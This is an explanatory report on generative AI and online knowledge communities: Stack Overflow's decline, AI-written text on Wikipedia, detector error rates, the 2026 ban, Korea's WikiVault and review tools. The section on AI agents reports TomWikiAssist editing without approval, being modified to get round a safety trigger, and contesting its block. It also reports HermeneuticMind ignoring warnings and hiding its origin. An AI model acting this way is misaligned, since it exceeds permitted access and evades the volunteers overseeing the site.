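In 2026, the programmer asks a chatbot. The first fix fails when the clocks change, the programmer says so, and the chatbot supplies a better one. This may take two minutes instead of two hours. But nobody else sees the problem, the failed fix or the correction, so the next person has to start again. Kim and colleagues note that other people cannot check a private exchange and that no public archive keeps it.

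Coding questions move especially easily into private conversations with AI because programmers can run the code and see whether it works. They need other people's votes less than someone with a legal or medical question does. Many also use AI inside their code editor, so they never visit a website. These differences may matter as much as whether a question asks for facts or experience, since r/techsupport and r/legaladvice answer factual questions and their group of subreddits did not shrink in the months after ChatGPT's release.

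In October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community told critics that they were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The old answers are still there, and AI companies pay for access to them. People also still solve problems, and Huxiu suggests that new knowledge may move into official documentation, small personal sites and the private logs of AI companies.

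Official documentation can be public and well checked, but its writers cannot foresee every problem. For the public, private chat logs are a poor substitute for Stack Overflow, because only the company that holds them can learn from them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this gives the leading AI companies an advantage over new competitors, who have less and less fresh public text to train on. The leading companies may lose little, since they can learn from a programmer's report that a fix failed. Only the companies could measure how much of what Stack Overflow lost has moved into these logs.

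### Which site does Wikipedia resemble?

Wikipedia's articles are more like Stack Overflow's answers than like a Reddit discussion. They contain facts that a chatbot can summarise, and Wikipedia has already lost search visits to AI Overviews. Wikipedia cannot rely on personal experience, which may protect Reddit, because its verifiability policy requires published sources even for what an editor knows firsthand.

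Wikipedia also depends on its readers, but not for questions. Its editors can write about a new law or a politician's death without waiting for anyone to ask. When someone asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site loses the question and any answers it would have received, whereas a Wikipedia article loses no content when someone reads an AI Overview instead.

Stack Overflow's fall of more than 99% is therefore a poor forecast for Wikipedia. The closer parallel is Stack Overflow's loss of newcomers who would have asked a basic question and stayed to help, because Wikipedia could also lose future volunteers while its articles still look much the same.

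## How much AI-written text enters Wikipedia, and how do editors handle it?

The volunteers who stay on Wikipedia also have more to check, because anyone can now produce a plausible article in seconds. In August 2024, roughly 5% of new articles on English Wikipedia were AI-written, meaning mostly produced by a language model, and later estimates are higher. The text often cites real sources that do not support its claims. English Wikipedia banned most AI-written text in March 2026, but editors often cannot prove how someone wrote an article. There is little evidence so far of the ban's effect.

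### Estimates since 2024

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, to check recently created articles. A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Articles from before the release of GPT-3.5 almost certainly had human authors, so the researchers set each detector's threshold for AI-written text to flag only 1% of them.

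At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones. The English sample had about 3,000 articles created in August 2024, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

Brooks and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because detectors miss some AI-written text. But the figures also include false alarms. The two errors combine as follows:

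flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of articles that are AI-written, s is the fraction of those the detector catches, and f is the fraction of human-written articles it wrongly flags. If 5% of articles are flagged and f is 1%, the true share is 4.5% when the detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and 8.2% when it catches half. Even if the detector catches all of them, the true share is still about 4%.

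Detector estimates for later dates are higher, at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. They are not directly comparable with the 2024 estimates because they include drafts, many of which never become articles. Newer models may also be harder to detect, which could explain part of the apparent fall over the winter.

The web as a whole probably contains a much larger share of AI-written text than Wikipedia does. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for false positives and false negatives in detection. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. That estimate covers old and new pages, while Wikipedia's 5% and 20% apply only to new material, and most of its articles are older than ChatGPT.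 However, counts of new articles miss any AI-written paragraphs that people paste into old ones.

### What a detector's score means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. An editor runs it on 1,000 articles. The table shows the results if 15% of them are AI-written and if 1% are.

| | 15% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles | 150 | 10 |
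| Correctly flagged | 135 | 9 |
| Missed | 15 | 1 |
| Human-written articles wrongly flagged | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94% | 48% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but when AI-written articles are rare, the 990 human-written ones produce about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine correct flags. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence that AI wrote a new article if the source is known to produce a lot of AI text, but it is about as likely to be wrong as right if the article comes from editors who hardly ever use AI. Running this detector on all 65 million Wikipedia articles would wrongly flag roughly 600,000 of them.

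People who judge by eye can do worse. The guide from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who look for AI-written text, warns editors not to rely much on their own impressions. It cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. If someone who is right about 90% of both kinds of article checks 1,000 articles, and 15% are AI-written, that person will flag 135 AI-written articles and 85 human-written ones, so nearly four in ten flags would be false. If only 1% are AI-written, 99 of the 108 flags would be false. Editors probably do better in practice, because they mostly look at articles that already seem suspicious for other reasons.

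Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, ran years of its students' past work through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Researchers at Princeton and the University of Mississippi, working with Wiki Education's chief technology officer, got the same result on student edits from 2015 up to the launch. But Pangram had trouble with bibliographies and outlines, where much of the text is not ordinary prose.

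The old student work cannot show how much AI-written text Pangram misses. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure this. Wiki Education is also concerned about "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors.

### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education has also done the most detailed check of what is wrong with AI-written articles. Its programmes bring in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In January 2026, its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported that Pangram had flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 articles created through these programmes since 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

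Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

The false sentence about sea otters living to forty shows why this is hard to catch. It originally had no source, so an editor could delete it or ask for one. A chatbot might add a real book on marine mammals and a believable page number. An editor would then have to get the book and read the page to find the error. Even then, the editor would know only that the page doesn't contain the claim, which could still be true.

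The fault probably arises because a language model can produce a sentence from its training and then attach a source on roughly the right subject, whereas a careful editor reads the source before writing down what it contains. WikiProject AI Cleanup's main page gives an example, which 林 (2026) describes in the Taiwanese news article *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. AI-written paragraphs in the Wikipedia article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, cited real German and French works, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

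Wiki Education's figures have no comparison group. Staff did not check the articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, so nobody knows how many of those would also have failed. The reviewers also knew that the detector had flagged the articles they were reading. Students who write their own text misread sources too, but it would be surprising if students who had read their sources got nearly every cited sentence wrong.

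The articles also date from mid-2025 at the latest, and models have improved since, though this may not have solved this particular problem. At a panel in September 2026, Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest useful sources, but usually fail when they have to match each claim to the source it came from. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found a verification failure in every piece of student text that Pangram had flagged. These are the experiences of two people, and Wunsch was looking for failures. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

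Some AI-written articles are advertisements. Brooks and colleagues found that flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their authors or took one side of a controversy. Writing an advertisement in Wikipedia's neutral tone used to take some skill, which deterred people, but Ross argues that AI has removed this barrier. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even an obscure article has become worth manipulating.

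AI-written text can also reach Wikipedia indirectly, through the sources that human editors choose. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported on a joint effort by Wikimedia and the French news site Next, which had identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. If one of these sources contains an error, an editor who checks the reference may still find that it supports the sentence in Wikipedia. The number of references does not show how many of the claims are false, and some of the links may be older than the sites' use of AI.

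### The paid translators

A translation should be safer than a new article because it starts from a human-written original with sources. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. In three years, about 80 translators published 10,000 articles, half of them in Spanish and Portuguese.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that English Wikipedia's editors began to notice errors in AI translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, looked up the page and found nothing about the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad ones. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. The article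 on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, responded in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) with results from a study of 119 translations. Translators had changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had caused, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. If the two kinds of correction were similar in length, the AI had introduced problems into about a fifth of the text. Most of these problems were minor, since only 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning.

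In the study, careful translation of 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. OKA advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, roughly $2.30 an hour for full-time work, and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. That leaves two to eight hours per article, less than the study's average even at the slowest pace, although the study's articles may have been unusually long. Zimmermann told 404 Media that translators have no fixed quota and that pay depends on hours, but acknowledged that some of the worst cases came from people with unusually high output for the time they spent.

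Zimmermann also points out that editors raised problems of this kind with well under 1% of OKA's articles, and that there were no mass deletions. But that figure includes only errors that somebody found. A false citation can go unnoticed until someone opens the source, and most articles probably never get that check. Errors were easy to find in Lebleu's sample, but it is too small to give an error rate. To estimate one, people outside OKA would need to check a random sample of the 10,000 articles.

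Editors decided not to ban the programme. If an OKA translator receives four valid warnings within six months about text that fails verification, the next example leads to a block. Other editors may then delete that person's translations without checking each one, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them. OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they have not checked themselves. In addition to human review, it has also started using a second model to compare each translation with the original.

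### Seconds to write, hours to check

Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract, under which editors put real effort into what they add so that others do not have to clean up after them. That effort also limited how much anyone could add. Suppose an article takes five hours to write by hand and one hour to check against its sources. Each hour of writing then creates 12 minutes of checking. With a chatbot that produces an article in one minute, each hour of writing creates 60 hours of checking, 300 times as much.

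Few people would post 60 articles in an hour, and patrollers would quickly notice anyone who did. But thousands of people posting one article each would have the same effect on review capacity, and no account would stand out.

Volunteers used to save time by judging the writer. They could probably give some trust to someone who wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and look more closely at a clumsy paragraph from a new account. Ross thinks the loss of these clues is the biggest change AI has brought to Wikipedia. Most of the text Wiki Education removed had seemed acceptable on a quick reading. Its staff concluded that cleaning up the flagged articles had taken far longer than it had probably taken to create them.

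Volunteers make the same complaint. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another said that false statements and fake references took up an enormous amount of experienced editors' time. These are impressions, and such complaints come mainly from people who choose to deal with bad drafts. They don't show how many hours Wikipedia's volunteers as a whole spend on AI-written text, or how they would otherwise use that time.

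### From a clean-up group to a ban

A few editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 after noticing articles with an unnatural style. They found that they could reproduce the style with ChatGPT, and collected its stock phrases so that others could search for them, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. The project's guide now recommends that editors who find a suspicious sentence also check whether its source supports it, look at what else the same person has added recently, and talk to that person. Editors take cases they cannot handle alone to a public noticeboard.

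Wikipedia's rules developed more slowly. A proposed policy on large language models would have allowed AI-written text if the editor checked it by hand and disclosed which model had produced it, but the proposal did not win enough support. Until 2025, an editor who wanted to remove an AI-written article usually had to start a full deletion discussion, because there was rarely proof that AI had written it.

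In 2025 editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-written articles without a discussion. A supporter quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can generate bogus content quickly, editors need to be able to delete it just as quickly. The rule covers only pages with clear signs of machine generation, such as a chatbot's reply to its user, strange technical markup, or references that do not exist or make no sense. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as typing errors and dead links. A single faulty reference or a high score from an AI detector is not enough on its own. The information page calls this kind of deletion exceptional because few articles meet the conditions.

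Under a short guideline dated November 24, 2025, editors were not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). The guideline did not cover adding AI-written sections to existing articles, which left a large gap.

Editors closed the gap in March 2026, by a vote of 44 to 2. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

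- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate set of rules.

The information page limits the first exception to spelling, punctuation, formatting and small fixes such as splitting a long sentence. Anything that needs substantial rephrasing counts as forbidden rewriting. Editors can still use a chatbot to spot repetition in a long article, suggest an outline or criticise a paragraph, because the ban covers only text that goes into an article.

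The ban also shifts work from editors who remove text to those who want it back. According to the information page, editors usually have to name a specific problem before removing sourced text, but not if the text is known to come from a language model. Whoever wants that text back has to show that it meets the rules. This could save hours on every article, but the editor removing the text has to be certain, or nearly certain, where it came from, and according to the page, very often they aren't. An information page explains Wikipedia's practices and does not have the force of a policy or guideline.

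Since September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned people who paste chatbot text into its visual editor, which resembles a word processor. The software checks pasted passages that are long enough for hidden information identifying them as coming from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The person must then remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. The warning should reach people who don't know about the ban. The software misses text that has lost the hidden information, and it doesn't check whether the sources support the claims.

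German and Ukrainian Wikipedia also restrict AI-written text, while Korean Wikipedia permits a particular AI tool. heise online's *Weasel words and co* mentions a German-language page that warns Wikipedia's authors about serious rule violations involving AI text. Chinese Wikipedia has been slower to organise. Its clean-up project got a page on September 29, 2026, but the page was still a placeholder in October.

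### An AI agent with its own account

These rules all assume that a person decides to post the text. In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the episode most fully. On March 6, patrollers asked about a new article that looked AI-written. The account replied that it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own.

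The agent's operator was a technology executive, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent wrote on its blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, that it had instructions to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself, and that no person approved the changes. An agent's account of its own behaviour is not very reliable. The agent also described weeks of editing, although patrollers flagged the account within days of its first edits.

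One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Lebleu then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page, and a few days later the agent answered a question there about its purpose. An editor posted the string again, but it no longer worked. The agent's public code showed that its operator had since changed it. The agent then posted a long complaint citing Wikipedia's policies on civility and harassment, and lost access to its talk page as well.

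TomWikiAssist did little damage, and Wikipedia could block it under existing rules. Most of the effort went into the argument afterwards. It is more worrying that editors had so little evidence to identify it by. Rules about bots were designed for programs that make many edits very fast, but an agent can work at a person's pace. Patrollers caught the agent because its writing looked like AI, and it then identified itself. According to ForkLog, Lebleu said editors had been lucky that it operated openly.

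On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and hid its origin by using home internet connections. It stopped editing, and editors blocked it. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation also reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran. These edits did not appear on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). These cases can't show how common agents are, because an agent that writes well and never identifies itself may go undetected.

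### Have the rules worked?

The best evidence comes from Wiki Education's students. The share of their text flagged by the AI detector Pangram rose after ChatGPT's launch and peaked in spring 2025. That autumn, Wiki Education began telling students never to paste text from a chatbot, checking their edits almost as they made them, and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. The flagged share has since fallen to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in practice exercises and drafts. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

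The 25% figure is an extrapolation, so the drop from 25% to 5% is less certain than the fall in flagged text. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text so that Pangram misses it. But the flagged share had grown for more than two years and began to fall just as the programme started, at a time when chatbots were not becoming less popular. The programme probably reduced how much AI-written text students added.

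It worked before the March 2026 ban, though, and with resources that Wikipedia as a whole does not have. These students get training, an email soon after a suspicious edit, help from paid staff, and a teacher who sees the result. Someone who signs up to write about their own company gets none of this. The students' results are therefore good evidence that early warnings and human follow-up help, but only weak evidence of what a written rule can do alone.

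Nobody has published a comparison that isolates the ban's effect on Wikipedia as a whole. A fall in detector flags would not be enough to show that the ban worked, since AI-written text could also have become harder to detect. A more useful test would take random samples of new text from before and after March 2026 and check by hand how many of the claims the cited sources support.

Enforcement is also uneven. Wiki Education proposed some of its students' articles for deletion because the AI had made up their content, but other editors cancelled several of the proposals. Some students triggered alerts after copying a section of an existing Wikipedia article that contained AI-written text nobody had removed.

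The rules can also harm people who never used AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written themselves. They complained to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the panel of editors that handles serious disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation's Trust and Safety team, but both turned them down. This is only the editor's account, and a single case can't show how often such mistakes happen. In the earlier example with 15% AI-written articles, the detector wrongly flagged eight or nine human-written articles for every thousand articles checked, while a person judging by eye wrongly flagged 85.

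English Wikipedia offers some protection to people wrongly accused of using AI. Its guideline notes that some people naturally write like a language model, and requires evidence beyond style before anyone is punished. Authors can contest a speedy deletion on the article's talk page and ask for a review afterwards. These safeguards help experienced editors more than newcomers, who have been driven away by strict quality control before and may leave after the first accusation.

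When text is flagged as possibly AI-written, Wiki Education staff remove it from the live article and ask the author to quote the source passage that supports each claim. The text can return if the author does so. Authors usually can't prove that they wrote a paragraph themselves, but they can show that it matches its sources. Someone wrongly flagged therefore loses some time but can still get their text restored. The author also does most of the work, which leaves less for volunteers to do.

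## Can AI tools help volunteers instead of burdening them?

AI tools can save volunteers time, and the best evidence so far is for programs that pick out the edits that most need human review. Tools that write or translate text mostly help the person using them and leave more for others to check. The clearest example is WikiVault, a translation tool that a Korean Wikipedia editor built while the English, German and Ukrainian editions were restricting AI-written text. A few dozen people used it to add articles faster than the Korean community could review them.

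### Why Korean Wikipedia built its own tool

One long-time editor, among ten WikiVault users interviewed by Song and colleagues, estimated that Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors. Each contributor therefore has four times as many articles to look after as on English Wikipedia. Many subjects have few sources in Korean, so editors often create articles by translating them, usually from English. The Wikimedia Foundation had offered a translation tool since 2014, but some interviewees found its Korean poor. It also handled links and templates (reusable blocks such as the summary box beside an article) poorly, because they differ between language editions.

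WikiVault came out in spring 2025, with funding and testing from Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the volunteers. After a user chooses an English article, the software finds Korean counterparts for the article's links and templates, uses a language model to translate the text, and repairs the formatting. The user sees the translation beside the original and can edit the translation before publishing it.

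WikiVault can also draft an article from web search results, but translation made up about 99% of its use. One editor tried the drafting function on gochujang-jjigae, a chilli-paste stew. The outline was useful, but it relied on blogs and columns that the editor could not cite on Wikipedia, so they had to start looking for sources again.

WikiVault's developers worried that users would create articles quickly and leave the cleanup to others. Editors therefore have to find the tool in their settings and turn it on. Every edit made with it is publicly tagged, though a determined user could avoid this, and users see a notice that they must review the translation themselves. Korean Wikipedia did not require prior approval for such tools, and the developers did not announce theirs until people could try it, because they expected a long and unproductive argument about AI.

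### What 55 editors added

Song and colleagues used the tags to count what people did with WikiVault from May 2025 to late February 2026.

| | Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.1% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.6% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text | 814 million bytes | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

The 55 editors created an average of 138 articles each with the tool. Most were already experienced, and nearly 80% had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used it.

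The 27% is WikiVault's share of the new text, so Korean Wikipedia did not necessarily grow 27% faster. Some of these editors already translated by hand and would have added part of the text anyway. The count also includes citation and template code, which long English articles have a lot of. But at least some of the work was new. One editor translated an article they had put off for two decades, and another said an article with hundreds of references would have been practically impossible to translate by hand.

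### Did anyone check the translations?

To see what happened to articles after a WikiVault edit, Song and colleagues matched 1,767 existing articles that someone had expanded with the tool to similar articles that nobody had ever edited with it. The two articles in each pair were created in the same month and had similar length, topic, readership and recent editing. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them from four weeks before the WikiVault edit to four weeks after it.

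In the week after the edit, the WikiVault articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely than the others to receive another human edit and 5.4 points more likely to lose some text. Both differences had faded by the fourth week. However, about 99% of the comparison articles had no human edits in the weeks before the match. The comparison is therefore between a large edit and almost no activity, and a large translation made by hand might have led to just as much follow-up.

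New articles had no earlier period to compare with, so the researchers matched each of 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to another new article from the same week on the same broad subject. Both articles in each pair had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 13.7 percentage points more likely to lose text in the week they were created, but only 2 points more likely the week after. They started out 68% longer than their matches and were still 65% longer after twelve weeks.

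The study counts all human edits together, so some of the early removals may be the translators tidying up their own work. After the first week, the WikiVault articles received about as many edits as the comparison articles despite being much longer. Either each paragraph got less checking, or the translations needed fewer corrections. The study did not measure how many errors the articles contained, so it does not show which explanation is right.

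The interviews suggest that editors varied a lot in how they checked the text. One newcomer compared WikiVault's version with the English original and a Google translation before revising it. A more experienced editor usually published at once and planned to review the text later. Several editors trusted the sources cited in the English article, partly because some of those sources are hard to get in Korea.

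That trust is risky even when the translation is perfect. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that about 30% of the claims checked in the body of English Wikipedia biographies had no support in their publicly accessible sources. A translation copies an unsupported claim along with its citation, so the claim looks just as well sourced in Korean.

### The backlog and the daily limit

Korean Wikipedia already kept a list of unreviewed machine translations and held events to work through it. WikiVault made the list grow much faster. One administrator put it at 3,366 articles, though some of these may have come from other tools. Editors created a separate list for WikiVault translations and formed a team to review them, but the backlog persisted.

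A rough calculation shows why. The 7,607 new articles amount to about 25 a day, so if a proper review takes an hour, checking them all would take about 25 hours a day. About 20 people used WikiVault in an average month, so each would have had to spend about an hour and a quarter a day on reviews to keep up.

On February 23, 2026, after a public discussion, the community limited how many times each person can use WikiVault in a day. The editor who proposed a limit feared that someone would otherwise propose banning AI altogether. Song and colleagues' data end on the day the limit began, so they can't show whether the limit worked. The backlog will shrink only if volunteers review more translations each day than WikiVault's users add.

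### English choices in Korean articles

A translation can be accurate and well sourced and still fit badly into Korean Wikipedia. English Wikipedia may call an athlete one of the world's best if a source supports it, but one Korean administrator considered this a breach of neutrality. The administrator also had to replace English Wikipedia's Russian-derived spellings of Central Asian names. Another editor liked the English article on Malaysia but noted that Malaysians might see their country differently and that Korean readers might need different information.

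The administrator had also noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style and summary boxes as the correct ones. This is one person's impression, but editors may well question the choices made in an article less often now that importing one is so easy.

Some editors responded by focusing on what WikiVault could not supply. They held an editing event on local subjects, and one travelled to the historic cities of Gongju and Buyeo to gather photographs and other material. The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable, so the translations do not seem to have crowded out Korean subjects. That could change if many more people used the tool.

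### A harder start for newcomers

One newcomer told Song and colleagues that without WikiVault they might have given up while learning Wikipedia's technical conventions. *LLMs in Wikipedia* reports similar benefits from ordinary chatbots, based on interviews with 16 editors who had used them. One inexperienced editor, who had to pay for transport to a library, used a chatbot to learn about a subject before going. Another, whose first language was not English, used ChatGPT for proofreading.

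But someone still has to decide whether a chatbot's paragraph is neutral, whether its sources support it, and whether it belongs in an encyclopedia. Newcomers have not yet learned to do this. One newcomer reread a chatbot's text several times but could not tell what to cut until another editor pointed out the problem. An editor with 20 years' experience said that a chatbot helped because they knew at once which suggestions Wikipedia would allow, but that a new user would accept them all.

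New editors have traditionally started by fixing spelling mistakes and making other small repairs, and learned the rules from the responses to their edits. With a chatbot, they can start with a whole article, so the first response may be a rejection. Almost as soon as one interviewee submitted a draft, someone wrote that the community did not want that kind of material. Experienced editors who reworked a chatbot's text more often received praise or went unnoticed.

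The interviews explain how chatbots could put newcomers off, but they can't show how often this happens. Only four of the 16 participants said they had made just tens or hundreds of edits, and much of the evidence about beginners comes from experienced editors describing other people. The study also excluded anyone who had never used a language model. It acknowledges that some newcomers may always have wanted to start with a whole article, in which case chatbots only make it easier to try.

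If newcomers skip the small jobs, Wikipedia could later run short of people who can review. Most of WikiVault's users learned to judge translations through years of doing work that the tool now does for them. Song and colleagues ask where the next generation of such editors would come from.

### Tools that look for vandalism

Checking tools point volunteers to possible problems without changing the text. Researchers often rate these tools by AUC, the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool.

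The strongest result comes from Wikidata. In 2017 a vandal listed the pop song "Despacito" there as Bulgaria's national anthem, and iPhone users who asked for the anthem got that answer. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such a change into a short piece of text, which a language model then scores. A second program combines the score with details such as the age of the editor's account to estimate whether somebody will revert the edit.

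The system reached an AUC of 0.92. To catch 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to read 29% of edits, compared with 55% using the older system, so the same volunteers could cover almost twice as many edits. On a separate sample judged by an experienced editor, the figure for the new system was 30%. The new system was also fairer to newcomers, halving the gap in accuracy between new and experienced users.

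These figures come from past edits, so nobody has yet measured how many hours patrollers would save. The main test counted an edit as vandalism only if someone had reverted it, so errors that nobody noticed counted as good edits. The system may therefore miss the fluent, wrongly sourced sentences that chatbots produce. According to Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025), the Foundation was preparing in December 2025 to put a Wikidata model of this kind into everyday use.

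### Tools that find contradictions and missing citations

Wikipedia articles sometimes contradict each other. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but another page dated the title 23 years earlier. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a tool that finds such conflicts. It takes one fact, searches the rest of English Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it, and shows an editor the evidence with an explanation.

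Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The gain would probably be smaller in normal use, because the researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions.

A random sample of 700 facts gives a better idea of CLAIRE's accuracy. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. An editor checking flagged facts would therefore find a contradiction in about one of every two, compared with about one in 30 when checking facts at random. CLAIRE may also have missed some contradictions. On a harder set of facts, chosen to include many contradictions, its AUC was 0.75.

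If 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact, tens of millions of facts are affected. CLAIRE cannot determine which version is right, so an editor still has to look up the sources. The tool greatly speeds up the search for errors, but it finds far more contradictions than volunteers could resolve.

Tools that look for missing citations have the same problem. Editors had already put "citation needed" tags on more than 550,000 English articles by September 2025, according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026). Their system estimates which sentences need a source. The version now running was right about 68% of the time across ten languages, with an AUC of 0.75.

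The test used sentences from Wikipedia's best articles, half with citations and half without, and 66% of the system's flags were correct. In everyday use, it examines only sentences that have no citation. If a fifth of those need one, only about a third of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Baigutanova and colleagues had not yet tested the system with editors. Its first purpose is to show outside users of Wikipedia how well sourced an article is, which does not depend on every flag being right.

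### Can software check the sources?

The main fault in the AI-written articles that Wiki Education examined was that they cited real sources that didn't support the text. None of these tools addresses that problem. A program that checks for it has to identify the claim, download the cited page and decide whether the page supports the claim. In early 2026, a Foundation researcher tested each step on citations that people had just added to English Wikipedia (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*).

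The program could not evaluate almost half of the citations. About 10% had no web link or no clear claim, roughly a quarter of the websites blocked the download, and others put the text behind a paywall or another click. The false sentence about sea otters cites a real book on marine mammals, so the program would probably fail to check it at the first step. Websites are blocking more automated visitors because of AI crawlers, so the share of citations that software can check may fall.

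The researcher also read the sources for 51 of the claims, all from people with fewer than ten edits. The sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partially supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest of the claims cited pages that were not in English or would not open properly. This small sample from beginners probably looks worse than Wikipedia as a whole, but it suggests that a good tool could find many claims that lack full support.

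Partial support is hard to handle because sentences contained four or five separate facts on average. In a test on 37 claims, a medium-sized open model from OpenAI agreed fairly well with the researcher but tended to be too strict. It did not accept one claim because the source didn't mention that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. A patroller would probably let that pass, and a tool that keeps flagging such omissions soon becomes a nuisance.

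Volunteers can already use a simpler version. Alaexis's *AI Source Verification* describes a program that lets an editor click on a reference and have a language model check whether it supports the claim. The program had only 14 active users in early 2026. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion*, the Foundation plans to offer similar suggestions to English Wikipedia editors with at least 250 edits, but the task was still open in July 2026.

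Whether citation warnings add to reviewers' work or reduce it will depend on who receives them. In December 2025, people added citations in about 78,000 edits through English Wikipedia's visual editor. If software could check half of those edits and flagged a quarter of the ones it checked, it would produce nearly 10,000 warnings a month. If these went to patrollers, they would have to read thousands of sources. If the warning instead appears while someone is still writing, that person can fix the citation before anyone else has to check it. But a false warning could discourage a beginner, and Foundation staff were still discussing whether newcomers should see the warnings.

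### The Foundation's "human-first" strategy

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation published an AI strategy that it calls "human-first", because it aims to support volunteers rather than replace them. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* explains that the Foundation could not afford to use AI across the whole site and chose a few areas instead. An extract from the announcement in The Living Library lists them:

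- automating tedious tasks for moderators and patrollers;
- making information easier to find, so that editors have more time for discussion and judgement;
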